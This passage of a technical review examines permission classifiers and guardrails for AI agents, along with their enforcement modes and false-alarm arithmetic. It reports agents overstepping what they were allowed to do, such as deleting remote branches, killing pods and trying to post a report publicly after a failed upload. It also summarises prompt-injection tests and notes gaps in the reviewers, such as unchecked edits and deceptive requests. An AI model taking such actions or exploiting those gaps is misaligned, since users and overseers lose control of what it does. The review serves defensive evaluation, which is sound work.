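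Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most useful one in the table because the actions were real. But it is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the filter, which probably makes the 6.6% look a little better than it should.

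The 0.4% is also somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't state whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits that would never have reached the classifier. If they do, the false-alarm rate among the calls the classifier judges is higher.

OpenAI's figures, from April 2026, measure somewhat different things. In a sample of internal sessions from March, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. It correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included other categories, such as destructive deletions, though they consider many of the extra misses too minor to deserve a denial.

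The 99.1% is the share of all requests that were approved, so the remaining 0.9% is not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable requests that were denied. Suppose that 1,000 requests include ten dangerous ones. A reviewer would approve 99.1% if it denied nine of the dangerous requests and nothing else, but also if it denied nine harmless requests and let all ten dangerous ones through.

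OpenAI narrowed this gap by measuring approval on requests that users had approved. If those users were always right, the 0.9% that Auto-review denied would all be false alarms. But in the same post, OpenAI gives careless approval as one reason for building Auto-review, so some of the denials may have been correct. The sample also leaves out the requests that users refused, which are the best evidence about misses.

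The two companies' figures can't be ranked either. OpenAI's miss rate of 9.7% comes from synthetic cases, while Anthropic's 17% comes from real actions. Anthropic's classifier missed only 5.7% of synthetic data leaks, so the choice of test can change the miss rate by more than the gap between the companies. False-alarm rates are also hard to compare, because Auto-review judges only what the sandbox stops, while auto mode judges every shell command that no rule has already settled. The denominator matters too, since the seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot are about 1% of the reviewed requests but 0.07% of all actions.

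### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push that the user never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

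The classifier's instructions set a fairly clear policy on consent, and the errors come from applying it. Whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The current documentation is stricter and requires the user's message to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't authorise a force-push, because it doesn't name the branch. The user can't override a few blocks, such as the one on sending private data outside.

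Anthropic says auto mode would block the branch deletion, which was irreversible and only vaguely requested. If the user had written "delete the remote branches old-login and old-search", the same command should go through. A request like "clean up old branches, including the ones on the server" falls in between. The user has given permission to delete remote branches, but the agent still chooses which ones, and careful people might disagree about whether that permission is enough.

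Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), of Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested auto mode on this sort of request in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts for four chores: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit the request was, how many items it might cover and how risky the setting was. For each prompt, they listed in advance the items the user had authorised and placed similar unauthorised items nearby. They ran Claude Code in isolated containers and compared auto mode's decision on each of 253 state-changing actions with the list for that prompt.

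Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81.0%). Some got through by design, because auto mode doesn't review file edits inside the project directory. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unsafe. Inspecting an edit afterwards helps little when the file controls a live system. The classifier also did poorly on the 160 actions it did judge, missing 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocking 31.9% of the safe ones.

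Every branch deletion went through the classifier, which missed 17 of 22 unsafe actions and blocked 2 of 10 safe ones. The counts are small, but they make it hard to rely on Anthropic's assurance that auto mode would block the incident in its log. The missing branch listing may partly explain the errors, since the test depended on which branches belonged to whom, but Ji and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

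The researchers stress that their 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% describe different workloads and don't contradict each other. Their prompts deliberately put authorised and unauthorised items side by side, which rarely happens in ordinary work. Their labels are also open to argument. A language model applied the authorised lists to the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Some of the counted false alarms may be correct under Anthropic's policy. In one style of prompt, the user said only that a stale job "could use attention". The researchers treated this as authorisation to cancel the job, but auto mode's instructions require more explicit authorisation.

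The classifier flagged more actions when the stakes were higher, both rightly and wrongly. When the prompts moved from low-impact settings to high-impact ones such as a production queue, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. This fits Anthropic's own account that the classifier is better at recognising a risky command than at deciding whether the user asked for it.

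### Later versions and outside tests

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). It is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, and its classifier runs by default on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. The default rules blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch in March but now allow them. The March error rates therefore apply to a different model and different rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports several new tests but doesn't update those rates.

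In one of the new tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen. On the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those it used to miss and missed about 2% of those it used to catch, which is better evidence that the improvement was general.

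Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two companies' products on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the agents rather than their reviewers. With no permission checks, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, compared with 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Auto-review therefore stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked. Auto mode had almost none to stop, so the test can hardly measure what its reviewer contributed and, like the published error rates, can't rank the two reviewers. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

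Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. Anthropic writes in its documentation that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety", and advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and they don't expect such systems to become one. They also say it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

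### Asking the model less

Both reviewers rely on a model for one overall verdict, and how cautious they are depends largely on how their instructions are worded. JevAct, a research system described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), uses a model for narrower judgments. Before any agent runs, JevAct compiles a written policy into a program and a list of yes-or-no questions for each tool that changes data. When the agent proposes a call, the program checks whatever the tool records can settle, such as dates and amounts. A separate model, Kev, answers questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the user asked for the action.

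Kev returns a probability for each answer, without an explanation. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only when the probability of "yes" is 5% or lower. The operator can adjust this threshold, and a number is easier to test than a phrase like "err on the side of blocking". The threshold may still be wrong, and according to the paper, nothing guarantees that such probabilities are accurate.

The compiler drops any question that Kev confidently marks as a violation on more than 10% of a tool's trial calls. This removed 17 questions for the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The researchers also built a check to stop agents from giving up too early, but they switched it off for the airline tasks because, in trials, it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in conversations that had otherwise gone well.

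With the early-exit check on, all eight agents tested on τ²-bench's telecom tasks improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 points. On the airline tasks, four of six agents improved on that measure and two got worse. These results cover the whole system, including the extra chance to revise a flagged call, so they don't show how good Kev's judgements were on their own.

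For the branch deletion, dividing the work this way would let a program look up which branches are merged and who last worked on them. The model would then only need to decide whether the user's words covered the shared repository, but that is still the kind of question that auto mode's classifier got wrong most often.

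## Choosing what a check does when it fires

A reviewer that often misreads consent can still be worth running if its mistakes do little harm. The harm depends largely on the enforcement mode, meaning what the system does when a check fires. Operators can usually set the mode separately from the rule, so the same rule against deleting remote branches can add a line to a log or end the agent's session.

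### The modes in order of force

| Mode | Does the flagged action run? | Who pays for a false alarm | What a miss costs on top of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Yes | Whoever reads the log | Investigators have no entry to start from |
| Warn the agent | Yes, unless the agent changes course | The user, if the agent drops a sound step or source | The agent carries on as if nothing were wrong |
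| Warn a person | Yes | The person, who looks for nothing | Nobody goes to check |
| Ask and wait | Only if the person approves | The person, and the user whose task stands still | Someone who expects to be asked isn't watching |
| Refuse with a reason | No | The user, through a retry or a failed task | The agent gets no correction and may repeat the action |
| Refuse and repair the call | A changed version runs | The user, who gets something other than the original request | The faulty call runs unrepaired |
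| Stop the session | No, and nothing after it runs either | The user, who loses the rest of the run | Later steps build on the damage |

If a check misses a harmful action, the damage happens in every mode, because a check that doesn't fire has no effect. In the first three modes, the damage may happen even if the check correctly flags the action, as with the branch deletion under AWS's LOG_ONLY setting.

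The enforcement mode also determines who bears the burden of a false alarm. In record-only mode, it falls on whoever maintains the rule, who can also correct it. In modes that ask for approval or are stricter, it falls mostly on users, who often can't change the rule but may be able to switch the check off.

Agent Control, an open-source guardrail framework built by the company Galileo, offers five responses: deny, steer, warn, log and allow. In a demonstration from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, an agent writes monthly account summaries to bank customers. Its first draft contains a full account number. A "steer" rule catches this and returns guidance to show only the last four digits, and the agent rewrites the draft. Steering is enough at this stage because nothing has left the system yet. Separate "deny" rules then check the call that sends the email and would block it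 if it contained credentials.

### Forerunners

SELinux, an access-control system in the Linux kernel, has two active modes. In enforcing mode it denies whatever its policy forbids, and in permissive mode it only logs what it would have denied. According to Red Hat's *SELinux States and Modes*, an administrator can also make a single domain permissive, such as the one for the web server, while the rest of the system stays in enforcing mode. The administrator can therefore test a rule without making the whole system permissive.

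The permissive log is an imperfect guide to what enforcement would do. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* gives the example of a program that isn't allowed to read a certain directory. Under enforcement, the program might stop at the first denial, but in permissive mode it continues into the directory and triggers more log entries. The difference between the log and enforcement is probably larger for agents, because a refused agent tries something else, and a record-only log can't show what it would have tried.

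Kubernetes, which runs packaged programs across groups of servers, checks requests to change what is running. Its *Validating Admission Policy* lists three responses to a violation: deny the request, warn the client that sent it, or add the violation to the audit record. Operators can combine warning with auditing. *Pod Security Admission* lets operators set a different strictness for each response, so a team can enforce a basic standard while receiving warnings about violations of a stricter one.

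*Enforcement Levels* defines three levels for Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy-as-code system. At the default level, advisory, a policy may fail with only a warning or a log entry. A soft mandatory policy must pass unless someone overrides it, and the override shows that a person knowingly went against the policy. A hard mandatory policy cannot be overridden, only removed. HashiCorp recommends the advisory level for teaching good habits, and the soft mandatory level for rules that people may need to override in an emergency, such as a ban on setting up servers outside business hours. The level is separate from the rule's text, so two teams can enforce the same rule at different levels.

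These older systems mostly dealt with programs that cannot adapt to a refusal. A deployment script that Kubernetes refuses will usually fail, whereas an agent can read the refusal and write a different call. Refusals are therefore less disruptive for agents than they were for scripts, but they also give an agent the chance to look for a way around the rule.

### Warning or blocking

The argument for having a check only warn is that new rules are often wrong. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, gives unusually frank evidence from a product of Elina's own company. Maat uses fixed rules and no language model to check the results that agents hand to one another in a chain. It can be off, warn and let the chain continue, or intervene by stopping or redirecting the chain. Elina ran 522 trials in six simulated workflows, such as insurance claims and hospital triage, and planted errors in the data. In one insurance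 case, the agents approved a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810, and Maat stopped the chain before payment.

Elina then read all 94 cases in which Maat had halted a chain. In 45 it had stopped the planted error, and in 13 a real error that nobody had planted. One halt was a legitimate escalation by an agent that could not determine a payout. The other 35 were false alarms on correct work. In 22 of these, a component that counts failures had carried its count over from earlier trials, which switched the checks to their strictest setting. At that setting Maat required a stated source for each result, but it checked only one place and missed the sources that agents had supplied elsewhere. In eight other false alarms, Maat treated a valid empty answer, such as "no allergies", as missing data.

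These false alarms reversed the results in four of the six workflows. When Elina counted every halt without a verified defect as failed work, the guarded chains scored below the unguarded ones in those four, and by 60.8% in hospital triage. The first version of the paper had reported gains in all six, but three of the scoring programs had given full marks to any early halt and two others had accepted any blocking finding as a catch, so Elina withdrew the claim. In warn mode, somebody would have had to look at a message for each of the 35 false alarms, but the correct work would have gone through. Elina therefore recommends warn mode for a new set of rules.

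If Maat had only warned instead of halting the chain, the 58 real errors would have passed to the next agent. One error did get through this way in the e-commerce workflow, where an agent kept counting revenue twice. The rule for that error was set to warn, so the chain continued with the wrong figure. Elina has since changed the rule to block.

Only intervention saves money downstream, because after a warning every later agent still runs. In Elina's trials where the guarded run either finished or halted on a verified defect, the cost of model calls fell by 53% in the insurance workflow and 47% in a business sales workflow, but by 1% or less in software development and in a workflow that mapped a company's processes. The saving depends on halting early, while a lot of work remains. A saving is also poor evidence that a check works, since halting correct work saves money too. In hospital triage,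 the saving fell from 49% to 21% when Elina excluded halts without a verified defect.

The stronger argument for blocking is that some actions finish before anyone reads the warning. Anthropic describes an internal session in which an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If an engineer had received only a warning, the deletions would have run while the engineer was reading it.

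*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among reports that described confirmed harm or a working attack, and where it was known whether the user could recover, 40% involved at least some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to write publicly about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the permanent share of all agent mistakes is probably lower. It is still high enough that an operator can't assume a backup will cover whatever a warn-only rule lets through.

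A warning about something the agent has read can come in time if the agent has not yet acted on it. Auto mode's two warn-only checks, the prompt-injection probe and the check on a returning subagent, both give this kind of warning. Discarding a subagent's results because of a false alarm would waste all of its work. If the results do contain an injected instruction, the main agent's next call still has to pass auto mode's other checks.

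### Staging changes so that they can be undone

An operator can also change what a mistake costs by delaying the moment at which an action takes effect. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files, which does this for file changes:

1. When the agent edits, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS keeps the change in a separate store. The agent sees the changed files, but the real ones stay as they were.
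2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed.
3. If the changes look wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage; in one, a supposed formatter deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight, without being prompted to look for destructive changes. The list of changes served as a warning after the damage was done, which worked because the damage could still be undone.

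In the other three tasks, the agent saw the damage and accepted it. For example, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. YoloFS still held the changes so that the user could reject them, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether real users would notice them. Each project had at most 41 lines of code, and a deleted folder is harder to spot when reviewing several hundred changed files.

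Staging also reduces permission requests, because the system doesn't need approval for actions it can undo. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS needed 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often (99% and 98%).

Some actions can't be staged. Once an agent has read a secret key, the read can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive path. YoloFS also can't stage or undo actions on other machines. If an agent deletes a remote branch, the deletion happens on the server, and restoring the local files won't bring the branch back. For remote actions, either the service has to offer a delay or recovery period, or the check has to act before the call.

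### Refusing and letting the agent continue

When auto mode's classifier blocks a call, the session continues. The agent receives the denial in place of the tool's output, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. In one of Anthropic's internal cases, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the call and prompted the user for next steps.

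Anthropic argues that this arrangement makes false alarms tolerable, because each one usually leads to just one retry. A rough calculation supports this. If every false alarm ended the session, and false alarms occurred independently at the published rate of 0.4%, a session of 500 calls would have about a 13% chance of finishing.

After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and hands control to a person. If the agent is running unattended, the run ends instead. These limits are a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

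These limits count denials whether or not the denials were right. False alarms probably cluster, since an agent whose legitimate task requires an action the classifier blocks will tend to propose similar actions again. Three in a row is therefore much more likely than the 0.4% rate suggests, and if it happens during an overnight run, the rest of the night is lost. Correct denials scattered through a long session, however, don't reach a person until the twentieth. An operator who can set these limits in another system might reasonably set them lower for production servers than for a test project.

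### Hard denies

A user can lift most of auto mode's blocks by asking for the action explicitly. A hard deny is a block that no request can lift while auto mode is on. By default, hard denies cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own rules. To carry out a hard-denied action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

A hard deny blocks an action whether or not the user agreed to it, so the classifier no longer has to determine agreement, the task it does worst. But it still has to recognise the action, so a leak that it mistakes for an ordinary upload gets through as before.

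When a hard deny is a false alarm, the user cannot proceed without leaving the mode. If a company has forgotten to list its own storage service as trusted, a developer there may find every upload blocked, and the quickest remedy is to switch to a mode with fewer checks. Hard denies therefore suit a short list of actions that almost nobody needs. Sentinel's hard mandatory level is stricter, since somebody has to remove the policy itself to get past it.

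### Does the reason help?

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent gains from being told why its call failed. Their guardrail, LeanGuard, checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They ran five Qwen models on the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench under three conditions: no guardrail, a denial that reports only that the call did not run, and a denial that also names the broken rule and adds a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

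| | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that the agent later carried out properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

When a check denied a call without feedback, agents often sent the same call again. One of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions. With feedback, agents repeated blocked calls less often, and more of them met the missing requirement and then made the call successfully.

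The effect on completed tasks is less certain. The loss under a bare denial is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller loss with feedback could be, and so could the two-point difference between the two kinds of denial. The largest model even had a lower success rate with feedback (71.2%) than with bare denials (75.9%). But in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare denials, the agent in the feedback condition was never denied anything, so feedback can't have caused those failures. Returning a reason takes almost no extra work when a rule produced the verdict, and these results make it a sensible default with a modest benefit.

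Explaining a denial doesn't help an agent when the rules leave no permitted way to do the task. Sankar and colleagues also ran LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with a policy that let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, even though every denial came with feedback. In the telecom part of the benchmark, where harmless tasks rarely require changing data, the completion rate stayed almost the same.

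### Repairing the call

LeanGuard can also look for a corrected call without the model's help. It tries small changes to the arguments, keeps only those that count as preserving the user's intent, and returns a corrected call only if it can prove that the policy allows it.

The researchers later ran this search on 1,613 recorded denials. Only 252 were caused by the value of an argument, which a small edit could fix. The others required an earlier step, the customer's approval, a different tool or no call at all. The search found a provable repair for 88 of the 252, typically in two milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method, and 18 switched the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card.

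No agent received any of these repairs, so their effect on task success is unknown. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that giving agents the repairs would help, because an agent that finds the right correction may already be doing better on the whole task.

The proof shows only that the repaired action complies with the policy. Whether the customer wants that action depends on the list of acceptable edits, which people write. For example, a customer who asked for a refund to a gift card may object to a refund to an old credit card, even though the policy permits it. If the repaired call ran immediately, the customer might learn of the change only from a bank statement. The check could avoid this by returning the repair as a suggestion for the agent to put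 to the customer, but that would add one more exchange.

### When the check itself fails

A check can crash, time out or lack the data it needs. When that happens, a system that fails open lets the action run, and one that fails closed refuses it. This choice is separate from the enforcement mode and is easy to overlook because it has no effect until a check fails.

By default, Kubernetes counts an error in evaluating a policy as a violation, but the operator can set it to ignore such errors. An error that counts as a violation gets the same response as any other violation, so a policy in warn mode produces only a warning when it breaks. A second setting covers missing parameters, such as an absent file that should contain a limit. In its security checks for running programs, Kubernetes sometimes applies its strictest standard when an error prevents normal evaluation, which is a middle course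 between counting the error as a violation and ignoring it.

A rule engine has to be designed with some care to fail closed. Suppose a rule allows a deletion if the branch is not on the list of protected branches, and the list fails to load. A carelessly designed engine finds no entry for the branch and allows the deletion. LeanGuard avoids this by distinguishing missing data from a false condition, and it admits a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without an error.

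If a guardrail blocks calls whenever it malfunctions, software faults can stop calls even when no rule has fired. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench, 72 were stopped by faults in the software that connects it to the tools. Reddy and colleagues instead had their airline gates let a call through if the gate crashed. That was reasonable in a simulation meant to raise task success, but it would be hard to defend for a gate on real payments.

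A check that requires approval can also fail because nobody answers. When YoloFS requests permission for an agent to read a file and nobody replies in time, it denies access, and the agent can go on with something else. Waiting indefinitely would be equally safe for the file but would stall the whole run.

A check that fails open without leaving a record is dangerous because the log looks the same whether the check found nothing or never ran. Kubernetes separately counts errors that prevented normal evaluation. Operators who let checks fail open should at least keep a similar count and set an alert on it.

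### Matching the mode to the action

A warning is enough only when someone can undo the action, and a refusal destroys more good work when the rule is less mature. The combinations below are an untested starting point. They leave out automatic repair, which Sankar and colleagues have tried only on recordings. "Ask and wait" works only if the questions are rare enough for people to read them, and in an unattended run it has to become a refusal.

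| | New rule, error rate unknown | Tested rule, some false alarms | Tested rule, very few false alarms | If the check itself fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo**, such as an edit under version control | Record only | Warn the agent or a person | Refuse with a reason | Fail open, with an alert |
| **Hard to undo**, such as overwriting personal files | Stage the change; if that is impossible, ask | Stage the change, or refuse with a reason | Refuse with a reason | Keep the change staged, or fail closed |
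| **Impossible to undo**, such as sending secrets outside | Ask and wait | Refuse, with an override for an authorised person | Hard deny, and stop the session after repeated attempts | Fail closed |

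## Measuring false alarms and deciding how many to accept

### Choosing the denominator

Published false-alarm rates use different denominators, so the same check can have very different rates. The 0.4% that Anthropic reports for auto mode is the share of benign tool calls that the classifier blocks. A developer is more likely to notice how many sessions a false block interrupts, and a team may want to know how many interruptions it gets in a working day.

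Suppose a session contains 200 benign actions that reach the classifier. If errors are independent, the chance that all 200 get through is 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 45%. The other 55% of sessions contain at least one false block, and the average is 0.8 per session. A developer who runs three such sessions a day would get about 2.4 false blocks, and a team of fifty would get about 120. With the fast filter alone, which flags 8.5% of benign calls, a session would average 17.

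In practice, false blocks probably cluster. If they always came in groups of four, with the same average of 0.8 per session, only about 18% of sessions would have any. Those sessions would be much worse, since a group of false blocks can reach auto mode's limit on denials. Both the number of affected sessions and the number of false blocks in each are therefore worth counting.

The denominator can also include unsafe actions. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested several checks on 3,520 attempts to change a database. In 1,600 of these attempts, something else had changed in the meantime without making the agent's action unsafe. One check wrongly blocked 1,280 of the 1,600, or 80%. Another 320 attempts were safe because nothing had changed, so the same 1,280 blocks are 67% of the 1,920 safe attempts. They are 36% of all 3,520 attempts. All three percentages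 are correct, and a vendor could quote any of them as "the false-alarm rate".

### From a false-alarm rate to precision

Precision depends on how common dangerous actions are. Anthropic's published rates don't include that number, so the calculation below assumes 10 dangerous actions in every 10,000.

| | Both steps | Fast filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benign actions flagged, of 9,990 | about 40 | about 850 |
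| Dangerous actions flagged, of 10 | about 8 | about 9 |
| Precision | about 17% | about 1% |

Even with both steps, roughly five of every six blocks would be false alarms, although the classifier blocks only one benign action in 250. Benign actions are so much more common than dangerous ones that blocking this small share of them produces more blocks than catching nearly all of the dangerous ones.

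In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous actions that the check catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The two-step classifier's precision would be 68% if 100 in 10,000 actions were dangerous instead of 10, and 2% if only one were. One team's precision figure therefore doesn't apply to another team whose agents attempt dangerous actions at a different rate, even if both use the same classifier. Precision can even fall when an agent improves, because a better agent attempts fewer dangerous actions, so a larger share of the alarms are false.

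The 0.4% figure is also somewhat uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 calls in its test were benign. If ten of them were dangerous, about eight of the 40 blocks would have been correct. That would lower the false-alarm rate only slightly, to about 0.3%, but mislabeled calls matter more as the measured rate gets smaller.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

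How many false alarms to accept depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss, and *p* now the probability that one particular action is harmful. If the check flags the action, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it lets the action through, the expected cost is *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

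*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

This assumes that a correct flag has no downside and always prevents the harm, but a warning often doesn't prevent it. If people act on only half of the correct warnings, a correct warning prevents only half of *M* on average, so *M*/2 replaces *M* in the formula and the threshold rises.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026), an independent researcher, weights a false alarm at 1, letting through an action that needed approval at 5, and letting through an action the guard should have blocked outright at 50. These weights give two ratios to try, with corresponding thresholds of 1/6 (about 17%) and 1/51 (about 2%). Turan chose the weights and did not measure them.

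Applied to the 10,000 actions above, with auto mode's published rates, they give these total costs:

| Cost of a miss | No check | Both steps | Fast filter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 50 | 48.5 | 852 |
| 50 false alarms | 500 | 125 | 882 |

If a miss does only five times as much harm as a false alarm, the two-step classifier is barely better than no check, because its precision of 17.2% is just above the break-even threshold of 16.7%. If a miss does fifty times as much harm, the classifier removes three-quarters of the total harm expected with no check. The fast filter alone is worse than no check at either ratio, because its precision of about 1% is below both break-even thresholds.

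The filter catches about one more dangerous action per 10,000 than the two steps together, but it also raises about 810 more false alarms. It would be the better choice if a miss did more harm than about 780 false alarms. If each false alarm wastes half a minute, that is six and a half hours of work. Deleting a production database can easily do more harm than that, whereas deleting a branch that a colleague still has on a laptop probably won't. So it makes sense to set the ratio separately for each type of action. The calculation also treats *F* as constant, although a person who has already answered hundreds of requests may read the next one less carefully.

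The formula can also be used to calculate, from a given threshold, how bad a false alarm is assumed to be relative to a miss. JevAct, the research system that asks a model narrow yes-or-no questions, treats an answer as a violation only when the model assigns that a probability of at least 95%. If that probability is accurate, the threshold is optimal only when a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. That ratio could suit a benchmark on which needless refusals ruin tasks, but few operators would choose it for payments.

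Many reviewers don't return a probability. Turan's guard uses fixed rules for clear cases and a language model to score the risk of the rest from 0 to 100. A score of 20 does not mean that 20% of such actions are harmful. To apply the formula, an operator would have to group past actions by score and count how many in each group were harmful.

Turan tried every threshold on a set of 125 actions by a coding agent. The guard flagged 88% of the safe actions when the threshold was a score of 10, and 26% when it was 35. To catch every dangerous action, it had to flag almost every safe one, and the lowest-cost policy was to send almost everything to a person. Turan attributes this to the difficulty of the cases and the 50-to-1 cost ratio, but the mix of actions probably matters as much. Turan labelled two-thirds of the actions (83 of 125) as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. At a probability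 threshold of 17% or lower, even a guard with no information about the individual actions would do best to flag them all. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary work, in which dangerous actions are rare.

### Disagreement over what is safe

Someone has to decide which actions were acceptable before any of these calculations can be made. Turan labelled the 125 actions as safe, needing approval, or to be blocked, then had a language model label them again in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance reviewer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious and compliance reviewers mostly agreed (0.71 on the two-person version of the measure), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed much less with either of them (0.42 and 0.47).

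The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so they disagreed on at least 42. If a guard flagged exactly 42 actions that only the pragmatic reviewer had labelled safe, and nothing else, its false-alarm rate would be 48% by the pragmatic reviewer's labels and zero by the cautious reviewer's.

The three reviewers were simulated, and their prompts gave them different attitudes to risk, so some of their disagreement was built in. Turan also deliberately chose difficult actions, and 54 of the 125 were ambiguous, such as installing a package or deploying to a staging server. Two engineers on the same team would probably agree more often about an ordinary day's commands, but Turan hasn't tested this with people. An operator can check with little effort by having two people label the same sample separately and calculating the false-alarm rate under each set of labels.

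Labels can also be wrong because the agent did something the tester didn't expect. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, wrote 60 office tasks meant to lead an agent to break a company policy and 60 that were meant to be harmless. They ran five models on every task, read the 600 records by hand and changed 32 labels. In 14 runs the agent had avoided the expected violation, and in 18 it had broken a policy on a supposedly harmless task.

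Those 18 runs are 6% of the 300 labeled harmless. Under the original labels, a check that correctly flagged all 18 would have shown a false-alarm rate of at least 6%. Labeling errors of that size would obscure any rate below 1%, so someone needs to read each flagged "harmless" case before reporting such a rate.

An action can also be partly acceptable. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their employer, Uber, runs on its customer-facing agents. A language model checks each user message and each reply, but not tool calls, against lists of what that agent should and shouldn't handle. Their benchmark includes 180 messages that combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one, such as a valid booking followed by an instruction to send data elsewhere. The guardrail blocked 92% of these. With the same verdicts, its false-alarm rate on the whole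 benchmark was 3.6% if mixed messages should be blocked and 17.1% if they should be let through for the sake of the legitimate part.

Tool calls raise the same problem when an agent joins a harmless test run and a force-push into one command. Auto mode's instructions treat the chain as a single action, so blocking it counts as correct if any part should be blocked. An operator writing a test set needs to decide whether to treat chains the same way before counting false alarms.

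### Comparing a new policy with the old one

Uber runs new policies beside the current ones in shadow mode, where the new policy's decisions aren't enforced. Counting how often the two policies differ is faster than labelling, but Pal and colleagues warn against treating the disagreements as errors, since the old policy can be wrong too.

Suppose that, out of 10,000 requests, the new policy blocks 100 that the old one allowed and allows 50 that the old one blocked. The two policies disagree on 1.5% of requests, but that figure would be the same whether the new policy fixed 100 misses and 50 false alarms or added 100 false alarms and 50 misses.

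Agreement between two policies doesn't prove that a verdict is right either, because both can contain the same mistake, as Yu and colleagues' compiled and hand-written airline rules did.

For traffic without labels, Uber has a stronger model judge the interaction, given a description of what the agent is for but not the guardrail's verdict. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. Only these settled cases count towards the error rates.

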